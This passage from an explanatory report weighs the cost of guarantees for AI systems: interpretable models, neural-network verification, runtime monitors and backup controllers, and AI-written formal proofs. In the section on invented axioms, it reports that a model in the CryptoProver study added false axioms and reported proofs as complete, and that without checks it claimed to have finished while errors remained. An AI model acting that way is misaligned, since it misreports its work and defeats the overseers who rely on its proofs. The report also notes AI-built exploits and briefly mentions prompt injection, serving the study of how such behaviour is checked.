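It is also unclear how much of Steerling-8B people can understand. By the company's measure, the concept module accounts for about 88 per cent of each prediction, but that figure includes roughly 100,000 concepts that nobody named in advance. The company tried removing the remaining 12 per cent or so, but kept it because the model lost too much ability without it. And whereas a GAM starts from facts such as age, Steerling-8B's concepts come from an ordinary neural network, so a user may learn that "legal language" made a word more likely without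 learning why the network detected it.

A commenter in a forum discussion titled *Steerling-8B* objected that training a model to match concept labels might make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The additive design largely avoids this problem, because each concept's contribution is actually part of the score. But the labels could still be misleading. Madsen and colleagues describe a known problem called concept leakage, in which training encodes information in a concept beyond what its name covers.

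The evidence on control is also mixed. The company had an AI judge rate text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed a chosen concept and how well it read. When the company turned up the concept inside the model, the text scored 1.25 for concept and 1.06 for readability. When it described the concept in the prompt of an earlier version of the model, the scores were 0.91 and 1.59. Overall, the built-in control worked about as well as prompting and fell far short of a limit that the model cannot cross.

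The approach is at least affordable. The main training run took about 161,000 GPU hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $320,000, excluding salaries and data labelling. This is a small fraction of the £18 million ARIA had set aside for its machine-learning team.

### Why equal accuracy did not win the market

When Rudin wrote, American courts were still using COMPAS, even though a free model with three rules performed as well. She blames the business model, because a company that charges for each prediction can't keep charging for rules that anyone can copy onto a card. The people harmed by a wrong prediction are also rarely the ones who chose the tool.

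The organisers of FICO's 2018 credit-scoring challenge told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, and did not expect an interpretable model to compete. One team instead entered an additive model, which is interpretable, and it won FICO's Recognition Prize. This shows that lenders could have used an interpretable model without losing accuracy, but it does not show that they adopted one.

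Medicine has been more willing to choose readable models. Doctors have long used simple scoring systems, of which there are hundreds, and researchers on the 1990s pneumonia project gave up a good deal of accuracy for a readable model. On another of the project's datasets, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. But these researchers were planning a trial on patients, not choosing between products as a hospital would. By 2018, Rudin saw medicine moving towards black boxes, and she expected radiology and patient monitoring to gain a great deal from automation.

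Legal duties to explain decisions have promoted the use of interpretable models less than one might expect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Rudin, European rules require only an explanation, and it is unclear whether it must be accurate or complete. American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons. An additive model supplies these directly, as the terms that lowered the score, but a lender can also keep its black box and approximate the reasons with a second model.

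A separate explanation of a black-box model costs little to produce but may be wrong. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time misdescribes it the other 10 per cent. If the law accepts such explanations anyway, a company gains little by paying for a model that doesn't need one. Developers of systems with proven safety limits have the same problem under the EU's AI Act, because a proof doesn't replace any of the tests the Act requires.

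Rudin proposed two stronger rules. The first would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. The second would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, predicts that the first rule would almost eliminate black boxes from high-stakes decisions. The second would cost companies little, and buyers would learn what they were giving up. A similar rule for AI controllers could require suppliers to publish the performance of the best verified alternative.

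### What carries over to proved safety

Rudin's argument suggests that the best policy a verifier accepts will often be nearly as good as the best policy overall. If a grid operator could balance supply and demand in many ways at nearly the same cost, at least one may be simple enough to verify. The evidence from language models is less encouraging, because the more readable models were either much less efficient or still only partly readable.

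An interpretable model can still be unsafe. GA²M was interpretable and accurate, but it would have underestimated the danger to people with asthma if nobody had inspected it. A proof checker rejects every violation of a stated requirement without relying on human attention, but a person who reads a model can notice a problem that no requirement mentions. Until the readable rules revealed the pattern, nobody in the 1990s project would have thought to specify that asthma must not lower the predicted risk.

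Once someone has stated that requirement, it is very easy to prove for a plain GAM. Changing a patient's record from "no asthma" to "asthma" changes the score by the same amount, *f*(1) − *f*(0), whatever the patient's age, temperature or other illnesses. If that number is zero or more, asthma never lowers the predicted risk for any possible patient. If the model has pair terms, a program also has to check each entry in the charts that involve asthma. The proof covers only the model's predictions and can't show that the hospital will treat anyone correctly. In a neural network, the effect of asthma may depend on all the other inputs at once, so a single subtraction can't prove the requirement for every patient.

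## What guarantees cost when the system contains a neural network

A verifier proves a requirement about a neural network by calculating limits on the network's output for every input in a range. This works well on small networks but takes a great deal of computation on large ones. Engineers therefore also build networks whose guarantee follows from their design, or leave the network unproved and check what it does.

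### Bounding all the outputs at once

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

A toy controller has one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and two neurons that compute ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*). The output is their sum, and the specification requires that it never exceed 1.5. The simplest verifier tracks the range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Each neuron produces a value between 0 and 1, so the verifier calculates an output range of 0 to 2, and the proof fails. The controller is still safe, because both neurons depend on the same *x* and are never positive together.

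The verifier can repair the proof by splitting the problem into two cases. If *x* is zero or more, the second neuron gives 0 and the output is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first neuron gives 0 and the output is also at most 1. Both cases pass, so the requirement holds. This method, called branch and bound, first calculates limits that need little computation, then splits only the cases that fail.

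Verifiers need less splitting when they use more elaborate shapes than a plain range. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a common one, the zonotope, as all the points reached by starting at a central point and moving along each of a list of directions by any amount from −1 to 1. Several neurons can share a direction, so the verifier tracks how their values change together.

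Splitting can make computation time grow exponentially, because each neuron that might be either on or off can double the number of cases. ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has 300 neurons per network, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Good bounds determine whether most neurons are on or off without a split, so in practice verifiers finish many of these proofs within two minutes.

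No method is likely to verify every neural network quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester made from logic puzzles. The task in each puzzle is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Manino turned each puzzle into a ReLU network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that handled every ReLU network quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known method can do that.

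Language models add a further difficulty because their inputs are strings of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier limited to querying the model may have to try them all. Proof is practical only if a compact rule can describe the prompts of interest.

### The networks in the 2026 competition

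VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In July 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of the problems in the main track (3,164 of 3,373), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But the researchers who proposed the problems knew roughly what verifiers could do, and many of the problems only require checking whether a tiny change to one image could alter the network's answer.

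| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision adviser | 13,000 |
| Image-recognising transformers in the competition | 68,000–76,000 |
| GPT-2, smallest version (2019) | 124 million |
| VGG-16 image classifier, the competition's largest network | 138 million |
| Steerling-8B (2026) | 8 billion |
| Kimi K2, an open-weight language model (2025) | About 1 trillion |

The leading American companies generally keep the sizes of their flagship models secret, so this comparison uses Kimi K2, which is about 7,000 times as large as VGG-16.

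Even that ratio flatters the verifiers. The 18 problems about VGG-16 start with changes to a single pixel, and the network has a simpler structure than a language model. Language models are transformers, which mix information from all parts of the input in a way that is hard to bound. The α,β-CROWN team supplied the competition's image-recognising transformers and deliberately made them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers. They classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly. Kimi K2 is some 13 million times their size. (Some larger image-generating networks in the competition also contained transformer parts, but only five of their inputs could vary.)

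Researchers have begun to verify pieces of real language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies the simpler stand-in networks that people use to interpret a language model. It proves limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the original when words are replaced with synonyms. For GPT-2, this had to be done one layer at a time because current verifiers can't handle the full model.

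Joining the layers into one proof would require every possible output of one layer to fall within the set of values checked for the next. In GPT-2's layer 6, the checked set was about five times too small. Retraining the stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proved difference by about 90 per cent, so a developer who plans for a proof from the start may get much further. Even a complete proof of this kind would show only that the stand-in resembles the model, and GPT-2 could still write something harmful.

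The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, anyone who relies on such a tool has to include it in the trusted base.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Two researchers, one of whom helps organise the competition, built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. AI has evidently made good verifiers much easier to write, but they still face the same explosion of cases.

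### Accuracy lost to a guarantee

Image classifiers give the most direct measure of how much a guarantee reduces performance. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no change to the image up to a stated size can alter the model's answer.

Another way to get such proofs, besides checking a finished network, is to limit how quickly the network's output can change as its input changes. A network has a Lipschitz constant of *K* if moving the input by a distance *d* changes the output by at most *K* × *d*. Suppose a network gives positive scores to cats and negative scores to dogs, and a picture scores 0.3. If *K* is 1, no change to the picture smaller than 0.3 can make the network classify it as a dog.

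The constants of successive layers multiply. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each have a combined limit of about 3,300, which cuts the guaranteed distance from 0.3 to about 0.00009. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the data without stretching it, so each layer and the whole network have a constant of 1. The proof for each image takes almost no extra time, but the network can't magnify the small differences that often distinguish one object from another.

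The table compares their largest models with ordinary classifiers on two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (1,000 kinds). The figures for ordinary classifiers are approximate and come from models that first trained on very large collections of other images.

| Benchmark | Best ordinary classifiers | LipNeXt, unaltered images | LipNeXt, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Over 99% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
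| ImageNet | About 90% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

On CIFAR-10, switching to the certified model would lower accuracy on normal pictures by about seven points and lead to at least seven times as many mistakes. For another 11 per cent of pictures, the model would give the right answer but without a proof that it was stable. On ImageNet, accuracy on normal pictures falls by more than 30 points. Some of this may come from the difference in training data, but a loss that large would rule out the certified model for most commercial uses.

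The guarantee also covers only small changes, up to 36/255, or 0.14, in total distance, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of that size shifts each value by less than one of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. At three times the distance, the certified share falls to 55.8 per cent. The guarantee does not cover fog, a new camera angle or an object the model never saw in training.

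Progress has been fairly quick. A leading 2021 design had 76.3 per cent accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 62.6 per cent certified accuracy. LipNeXt's improvement comes partly from synthetic training images and a much larger network. Without the synthetic images, its best scores are 85.0 and 73.2 per cent.

Verifying networks after training has produced lower scores, though for a different kind of change, in which every colour value may move by up to two steps. In the competition report, a standard network classified 83.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0 per cent. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but α,β-CROWN certified only 60.3 per cent. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 6.6 per cent for the narrower network. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, the wider network's unfinished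 proofs alone took almost 400 hours of computing. Some of those pictures could probably be certified, but doing so would take even more computing time.

Buyers can keep more accuracy by accepting a weaker guarantee. In randomised smoothing, the system classifies many noisy copies of each picture and combines the answers, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists a smoothing method from 2020 that certified 45.0 per cent of ImageNet pictures at a distance of 1. LipNeXt, whose guarantee holds with certainty, reaches 22.4 per cent at that distance. However, smoothing needs more computation because the network has to run many times for each answer.

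A stricter buyer might want a proof that the certifying program has no bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) provides one. Its result was 0.3 points below the best unverified score on handwritten digits, but about 30 points below on CIFAR-10. Much of the CIFAR-10 gap probably comes from the simple type of network used.

### A monitor and a backup controller

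A company that needs limits on a system's actions may not have to prove anything about the network if it adds a monitor and a simple backup controller, as in ARIA's original plan. Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up.

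The backup should work differently from the main controller. A second copy of the same neural network would offer little protection, because copies of a learned component tend to share its faults (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026).

Engineers don't always have to prove the backup safe in advance either. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with checks during operation. The system allows an action only if it already has a checked plan that would keep it safe afterwards. In their simulations, groups of F-16 aircraft with neural network controllers provably avoided collisions, even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

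A shield intervenes less drastically. It works out which actions are safe in the current state, allows the network's choice if it is one of them, and otherwise substitutes a safe action. If a neural network controlling a power grid orders an extra 300 megawatts and the shield can prove only 200 safe, the shield might order 200 and let the network make the next decision. The only loss is then one slightly cautious order, but the shield has to calculate a safe alternative in time, whereas a fixed backup is always ready.

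### The price of time on the backup

For a monitor with a backup, the loss in performance depends mostly on how often the backup is in control. If *A* is the yearly cost of running the grid with the network alone, *B* the cost with the backup alone, and *p* the share of time on the backup, then

yearly cost = *A* + *p*(*B* − *A*).

Suppose balancing a grid costs £3 billion a year today. Using only the neural network would reduce that to £2.7 billion, and using only a very cautious backup would raise it to £3.9 billion.

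| Share of time on the backup | Yearly cost | Saving compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £2,700m | £300m |
| 1% | £2,712m | £288m |
| 5% | £2,760m | £240m |
| 10% | £2,820m | £180m |
| 25% | £3,000m | None |

The operator loses 4 per cent of the possible saving for each percentage point of backup use, so at 25 per cent the system saves nothing over the old one.

False alarms could easily produce such shares. If the monitor wrongly rejects one of the controller's 17,280 daily orders and the backup then stays in control for 72 minutes, it runs for 5 per cent of the day. Handing control back after ten minutes would reduce this to 0.7 per cent and cut the yearly loss from £60 million to about £8 million.

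In the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control forever once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). On this grid, a single false alarm early in the year would cost the operator hundreds of millions of pounds unless someone restarted the network. Phan and colleagues return control to the network when doing so is safe and retrain it on its mistakes, which should make alarms rarer.

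The formula assumes that alarms come at average times, but they are more likely during storms or sudden surges in demand, when the world model is least reliable and skilful control is most valuable. If the backup's extra cost over the neural network is three times as high in those hours, running on the backup 5 per cent of the time loses £180 million instead of £60 million.

ARIA's application projects could have replaced these invented figures with real ones. On its web page for the programme that Dalrymple founded, ARIA lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunication networks as places to use its gatekeeper, but it reports no measured results from them or from its work on supply chains. The teams were waiting for a gatekeeper from the machine-learning organisation that ARIA decided not to fund, so the value of a gatekeeper on a real grid is still only estimated.

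### Checking answers and actions against rules

Amazon already sells a formal check on what language models tell users. Its Automated Reasoning checks, part of the Bedrock cloud service, became generally available in August 2025. A customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, Amazon's software turns it into logical rules, and the customer reviews the rules.

Suppose a company's handbook allows parental leave after 12 months of service, and its chatbot tells an employee who joined three months ago that she can take it now. A language model translates this exchange into logic, with "months of service" equal to 3 and "eligible" set to true. A solver then finds that these values contradict the rule, and the company can block or correct the answer.

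Amazon claimed that the checks were up to 99 per cent accurate. Even at that rate, a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a day would receive about 100 wrong verdicts, and accuracy could be much lower with a vague handbook. The solver's reasoning is exact, so the weak point is the translation from ordinary language, which no proof covers.

The checks add a delay because a language model has to translate the answer before the solver can start. At launch, they could not examine an answer while the chatbot was still writing it, so a user had to wait for the whole answer and then for the check. They worked only in English, could not judge statements that the rules didn't cover, and did not protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The product is useful for a company with clear written policies, but it gives much less assurance than a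 proof about a system's actions.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that PocketFlow, a small software layer around an AI agent's model, allows only permitted file reads, tool calls and steps, whatever the model outputs. This guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to act.

### Overheads that grow with the model

Verifying a finished network is the method whose compute grows fastest with network size. In the worst case, the compute grows exponentially with the number of undecided neurons, and the wider CIFAR-10 network shows that this problem starts well below the scale of a language model. Smoothing is more manageable because it runs the model on a set number of noisy copies of each input, so a model that takes ten times as much compute to run takes ten times as much to certify.

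Networks with a built-in limit avoid most of this growth. LipNeXt's two-billion-parameter model has about 39 times as many parameters as an earlier certified network, LiResNet, but takes only 3.4 times as long for each pass through the ImageNet training data. Making LipNeXt four times as wide also raised its certified accuracy on a 400-class version of ImageNet from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. These networks are still less accurate than ordinary models, and nobody has shown that the same design would work for a frontier language model.

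The resources needed for a monitor, shield or rule check depend on how complicated the environment is, how many kinds of action the system can take and how many rules apply. They don't depend on the number of parameters in the model, because the check is applied only to the proposed action or answer.

A better model may still spend more time blocked if its orders are more unusual. Suppose a new model could cut the grid's yearly bill to £2.4 billion on its own but doubled the time on the backup from 5 to 10 per cent. The backup would then cost the operator £150 million a year in lost savings instead of £60 million, but the operator would still save £450 million a year, nearly twice as much as with the old model.

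## Proofs written by AI and the falling cost of verification

Gatekeepers, sandboxes and backup controllers are mostly ordinary code. Until recently, proving that such code met its specification took months or years of specialist labour, but frontier models can now do much of that work. Bounded systems may therefore become cheaper to build, at least outside their neural networks, through the same progress that makes general models hard to compete with.

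### How a model finds a proof

An AI system usually finds a proof by repeated attempts:

1. A person, or sometimes another AI, states the theorem, for example that a gatekeeper never lets through an order above 200 megawatts.
2. The model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean.
3. A checker goes through the proof and either accepts it or reports the step that fails.
4. The model reads the error, changes the proof and submits it again.

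Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. If each attempt costs *c* and has an independent chance *p* of success, a proof costs *c*/*p* on average. At $2 an attempt and a 5 per cent success rate, that is $40, and nobody has to read the failed attempts.

Lean's inventor, Leonardo de Moura, points out that its proof-checking core is a short program and that several independently written versions of it can check the same proof. Other tools require more trust. Verus, which checks Rust programs, relies on Z3, a much larger automated solver.

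Even a perfect checker confirms only the theorem it receives. A model that can't find a proof may weaken the theorem or assume what it was supposed to prove, and the checker will accept the result unless something prevents such changes.

### What the Signal result proved

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* reports that Chuyue Sun of Stanford University and colleagues verified curve25519-dalek, a library of elliptic-curve routines that the messaging service Signal uses. They did not verify Signal's protocol, which governs how two phones agree on keys and change them during a conversation. Inc. Russia, however, reported that an AI tool had verified the protocol in half a day for less than $500, and that the same job had taken three specialists five months.

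People had already written contracts for the library's public functions that, like the specifications in s2n-bignum, define what each function must return. The researchers also supplied a trusted library of definitions and arithmetic facts, including 48 axioms accepted without proof. Their system, CryptoProver, then used Claude Fable 5 to write every intermediate specification and proof needed to connect the trusted library to the contracts. This took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99. The result passed all 2,031 checks in Verus, and the library's executable code had not changed.

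The result means that the functions return what their contracts require, provided the trusted library and Verus are correct. It does not show that the cryptography is secure, that the running time reveals nothing about secret keys, or that the contracts specify the right behaviour. Other researchers were analysing mathematical models of the protocol by 2016, according to Symbolic Software (2026), and a separate project called Signal Shot aims to verify Signal in Lean.

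Sun and colleagues warn that the two times are "not directly comparable". The 11.4 hours began after people had supplied the contracts, the trusted library, the order in which to prove things and the software that ran the model. The five months are calendar time, not hours worked. If the specialists' 15 person-months cost $225,000, and a fifth of that paid for contracts and definitions that the AI system later reused, the proof alone would have become almost 400 times cheaper. A team starting from nothing would still spend about $45,500, or about a fifth of the old cost.

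A second experiment was closer to verification from scratch, because nobody had verified the program before. The researchers wrote a formal version of the public standard for ChaCha20, an encryption method, and CryptoProver proved that a Rust implementation met it. The proof took 15 minutes and cost $4.14, though the program is small and the price excludes the researchers' work formalizing the standard.

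The study also gives a rough measure of how much a better model helps. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the curve25519-dalek task too, but took 62.3 hours and cost $856.55. Fable 5 was more than five times as fast and cost a little over half as much. Each result comes from a single run, on a library that the researchers chose partly because it suited the test. Two of the researchers also work at &Truth, a start-up that sells automated verification.

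### Invented axioms

An earlier version of the system only appeared to succeed. After 24 runs, which cost $1,452, the model's report listed 97.1 per cent of the library's conditions as proved. An audit found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the model had invented, and ten of those axioms were false. One false axiom implied that any string of bytes was the correct encoding of any point on the curve. Five other proofs had broken proofs elsewhere in the library.

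The researchers had instructed the model in its prompt not to add axioms or break other modules. They had mechanically enforced only one rule, that the specification under proof must not change, and it held through all 451 rounds. They later built eight such checks into the system and started new sessions more often, because the model added axioms mainly in long sessions. With a fresh start, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45.

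In this small but direct comparison of instructions with enforced limits, the limits did not make the AI less useful. Without CryptoProver's tools and checks, Fable 5 cost $1,117.17 to run on the curve25519-dalek task, more than twice as much as with them, and it reported that it had finished when seven errors remained.

### Benchmarks and seL4

Models are still much better at writing code that passes tests than at proving it correct. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* charts leading models from January 2025 to April 2026. It puts the gap between test and proof pass rates at 75 to 95 per cent in one comparison and 85 to 95 per cent in another. The chart ends with Claude Opus 4.7, which is older than both models in the Signal work.

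A better search method can improve results even when the model stays the same. In one experiment, splitting each task into smaller goals and repairing their proofs separately raised the success rate on a pilot set of verified programs from 46.2 to 69.2 per cent. The same approach did poorly on a benchmark made from the whole curve25519-dalek project, so CryptoProver's success probably depended a good deal on its design.

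seL4's proofs are a harder test, because they use specialised methods and depend on thousands of earlier results. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives two general reasoning models a theorem about the kernel's permissions. Both recognise that it comes from seL4, but neither can correctly apply the proof command that seL4's engineers use for such problems. The researchers instead fine-tuned a model to suggest one step at a time and added a program that repairs faulty steps. This combination proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a test set from seL4.

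That figure doesn't mean that AI could have done 77.6 per cent of the original work, because the test takes its theorems from a finished proof, and seL4's engineers had already decided which facts to prove and in what order. The theorems that AI failed to prove are also likely to be the most difficult. *PROMISE* (2026), another attempt on seL4, used older models such as GPT-4.1, and current models might do better on both tests.

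### Larger projects and company claims

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced the broadest effort so far. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports their claim that Claude proved 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries free of crashes under stated conditions. An independent program, Rocq (formerly Coq), checked the proofs. The work also exposed hundreds of errors. One error in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, so ordinary tests would seldom have triggered it.

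The stated conditions limit what the proofs guarantee. Claude derived its specifications from fuzz harnesses, short programs that test a library by feeding it random data. *Pre-QED* (2026) points out that each harness uses the library in only one way, so a proof can hold even if the library has bugs. For example, a harness might always open a file, read it and close it. The proof would then cover every possible file, but not a program that closes the same file twice. *Pre-QED* offers broader specifications, covering all permitted uses, for 29 libraries and invites others to prove them. Anthropic says that its guarantees apply only to particular properties, inputs and assumptions. They also cover only single-threaded programs for one type of processor, in a simulated Linux environment.

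*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a paper by Tobias Philipp, describes security software that an AI agent wrote and proved in SPARK, a language for critical systems. According to a summary by Vaughan (2026), the agent produced 77,700 lines of code, and a prover settled 49,280 proof obligations. But Philipp could prove that the output was correct only for a few routines with simple mathematics. Many of the other proofs show only that the program won't fail while running, for example by dividing by zero, so tests have to check whether its output is correct.

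GitHub tried leaving even the specifications to AI. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports more than 1,200 checked theorems about three existing codebases and real bugs in a drone's autopilot, with almost no human labour. The bugs are good evidence that the method is useful for finding faults. The number of theorems is weak evidence of safety, because the AI could prove many easy theorems and still omit one that is essential to safety.

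The specialist companies have published less evidence. Axiom said in early 2026 that its system, trained on mathematics, scored highly on a standard test of code verification, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). Harmonic has extended its Aristotle agent to the programming language C and the chip-design language Verilog, and Inc. Russia reports that chipmakers including Nvidia are testing the agent. Investors have put more than $500 million into Axiom, Harmonic and &Truth, but neither funding nor trials show that customers will pay for the finished products.

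### Code, specification, proof and audit

Suppose a company builds a verified gatekeeper for a power grid. It pays for the code (*C*), a specification that includes a model of the grid (*S*), a proof (*P*) and an audit by people who check that the specification says what the operator needs (*A*). A rival with no guarantee pays only for the code. The verified product therefore costs

(*C* + *S* + *P* + *A*)/*C* = 1 + *P*/*C* + (*S* + *A*)/*C*

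times as much. The table uses invented costs in thousands of pounds.

| Scenario | Code | Specification | Proof | Audit | Total | Ratio to code alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 150 | 700 | 50 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Proof 100 times cheaper | 100 | 150 | 7 | 50 | 307 | 3.1 |
| Code and proof both 10 times cheaper | 10 | 150 | 70 | 50 | 280 | 28 |
| All four 10 times cheaper | 10 | 15 | 70 | 5 | 100 | 10 |
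| Code 10, proof 100, the rest 5 times cheaper | 10 | 30 | 7 | 10 | 57 | 5.7 |

If only the proof gets cheaper, the ratio falls a long way, but even with a free proof the gatekeeper would cost three times as much as its code, because people would still have to write and audit the specification.

If AI cuts the cost of code and proof at the same rate, the ratio doesn't fall. *P*/*C* stays at 7, while (*S* + *A*)/*C* rises from 2 to 20. This is the most realistic of the simple cases, since the models that write proofs also write code. The extra cost in pounds still falls, from £900,000 to £270,000, but specification and audit then make up about three-quarters of it.

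The ratio falls below its starting point only if the combined cost of specification, proof and audit falls faster than the cost of code, as in the last row. This is possible for a grid, because the company can reuse much of the specification in its next product, but it is much harder for an office assistant, whose users want something new every week.

The evidence on human labour is thin but fits this pattern. Long before AI could write proofs, stating the requirements was half the work on the New York train software. Philipp estimates that AI reduced the human effort for one verified component about 40-fold, from 240 working hours, but only about 20-fold once he counts reviewing the results and preparing the agent. Those two tasks therefore took roughly as long as all the other remaining human work. He calls the comparison "illustrative only".

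Specifications should also take less work. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes an AI system that designs protocols for keeping networked computers in agreement and tries to prove them safe in Lean. Experts define the safety properties in advance, and researchers check the shared definitions once. They then need to review only what is new in each protocol. This saves the most work when many products are similar, much as Fiat Cryptography's general algorithms covered dozens of primes.

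### Faults after a successful proof

Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, says his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found further faults in the verified code through its own tests. He adds that a proof can't protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. Inc. Russia, which reports his remarks, does not say what the faults were, so they may have come from a weak specification or from code outside the proof. Wilson also has a commercial interest, because his company sells testing as an alternative to proof. Still, HACL\* and CompCert had similar faults, and Vaughan reports that the proofs in Philipp's software missed several critical defects.

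June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of Proofcraft raise a different concern, that developers who let AI write the specifications may feel safer than they are. Both worked on seL4's original proofs, so they don't object to verification in general. The danger is serious because a bad specification can make a proof easier to find. The quick proof then looks like a success to a hurried developer, and it also counts as a success for the model that wrote the specification.

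A verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program, shows how this could happen. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that copied its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so a developer who accepted it as the whole specification could receive a valid proof for a program that doesn't compress anything.

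Tests of the same program also provide some of the better evidence against the sceptics. According to kirancodes, a blog on programming languages, an AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times in search of faults. It found no memory vulnerabilities in the verified code, but did find a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software that runs every compiled Lean program. The proof had evidently excluded the faults it covered, but the overflow was in software that the proof assumed was correct. It therefore makes sense to use both methods and concentrate the tests on what the proof assumes.

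Proof can also find bugs that an AI reviewer misses. In *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the blockchain company Category Labs says its verification work exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked at a high effort setting, and also suggested ways to make its software faster. This is the company's own account, but it is evidence against the view that having a strong model read the code would make proof unnecessary.

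Software can also check some specifications. When Anthropic used Claude to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate tool confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* says that the proof took a little under two weeks. The comparison was possible because mathematicians had already agreed on the statement. A grid operator has no agreed statement to compare with, but its auditors could ask an AI to write bad gatekeepers that still meet the specification. Each one it produced would reveal a gap in the specification. People would still have to decide which behaviour counts as bad, so this would reduce the work of an audit but not eliminate it.

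### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof can stop working even if nobody changes the program. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), Quentin Ochem, chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, describes this happening to his proof of some code for moving data in memory. Seven years after he proved it, the code was still correct, but a newer version of the prover could no longer confirm it. Ochem expected the repair to take several days and kept postponing it. An AI agent did it in about an hour, with a few hints, and then revised the proof so that the prover's time limit could fall from 600 to 120 seconds.

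This was an easy case, because the specification hadn't changed and the code already contained notes on why it was correct. It is less clear how well AI would handle a change like seL4's single-use capabilities, which took about a person-year to verify. Anthropic says Claude fixed some of the errors it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs. That is harder than Ochem's task, but a much smaller job than redesigning part of a kernel.

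AI-written proofs may be harder to maintain. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues compared an AI's proofs for curve25519-dalek with those of the human team. The AI's proofs contained about a sixth less code but used one of the solver's most unpredictable methods more than four times as often. When this method fails on a large question, the error message may not identify the faulty step. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a similar problem with AI-written models of software, which can be correct but very hard to prove anything about.

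The readability of proofs would matter less if developers could afford to replace them with each release. At $467 per proof, a new proof of curve25519-dalek for every monthly release would cost about $5,600 a year and delay each release by half a day. If a gatekeeper could be proved again as cheaply and quickly, its maker could almost keep up with its rivals, since repeated proof would no longer put each version months behind. But the contracts would have to stay the same, because each new feature needs a new contract, which people have to check before the model can start the proof.

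### Attacks by AI and the demand for verified software

AI has made attacks on software much cheaper. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave its models known flaws in the code that runs web scripts in Firefox. Claude Mythos Preview turned them into working attacks in 181 of 250 attempts, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 managed two. Anthropic ran the test itself and had removed some of the browser's other defences. Claude Mythos Preview also used a known flaw in the Linux kernel to take full control of a machine, for less than $2,000 in computing.

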